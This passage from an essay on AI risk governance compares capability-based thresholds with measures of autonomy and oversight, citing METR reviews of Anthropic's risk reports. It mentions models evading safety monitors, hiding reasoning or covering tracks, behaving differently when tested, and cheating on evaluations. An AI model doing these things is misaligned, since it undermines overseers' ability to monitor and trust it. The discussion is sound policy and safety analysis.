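Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the numbers. All three still measure capability or its effects. The monitoring tests are closest to the question of control, because they test whether human supervision would work.

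### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

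METR's review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. Some examples missing from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had relied on limited capability before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined three main claims about Claude Opus 4. Two concerned the model's abilities. They were that it was unreliable on complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. The third concerned its inclinations, and was that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It thought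 Opus 4 might follow misaligned instincts without revealing them in its written reasoning, but considered this unlikely partly because the model's abilities were limited.

A simple calculation shows why reviewers prefer this kind of argument. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is the chance that a model is inclined to cause one times the chance that it would succeed if it tried. If the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, the risk can't exceed 1 in 10,000, even if the model is certainly malicious. If the chance of success rises to 1 in 2, reviewers have to show the chance of a dangerous inclination is at most 1 in 5,000 to keep the risk that low. No test of a model's behaviour comes close to that precision, especially if the model can tell it is being tested.

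The argument from inability also gets weaker as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models could complete half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This measure isn't directly comparable with the "tens of minutes" in the 2025 claim, which was about reliability, but few people would now reassure the public by saying that the best models can't work for an hour.

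### Do the rules follow importance or convenience?

One explanation for the focus on capability is that it is easier to measure. A developer can count operations during training and test capabilities before release, but operational autonomy depends on what customers do afterwards. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, many users' agents became more autonomous although the models were the same. A test of the model before release couldn't have measured that change. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable is direct evidence that ease of measurement influences the rules. The EU's use of computation is too, because computation isn't dangerous in itself.

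Convenience can't fully explain what developers choose to measure, since they spend months testing whether models can do AI research or help with biological weapons. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but couldn't say for certain, even with extensive private data.

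Capability also matters because it limits how much harm a model could do under any objective and any level of supervision. This makes it a sensible trigger for precautions, even if it isn't what makes a model depart from people's wishes. But such a trigger can miss systems like the hospital score, which did serious harm with very little capability. EU law covers such systems based on how they are used.

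Difficulty of measurement is also a weaker excuse for neglecting autonomy in a company's own products, because a developer knows which actions its agent takes without approval and can record how many of them a person reviews. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company oversees AI agents' actions on its own systems, along with measures of how much AI research AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. A regulator could set a minimum for the oversight measure, much as Article 14 of the AI Act already ties human oversight to a high-risk system's level of autonomy.
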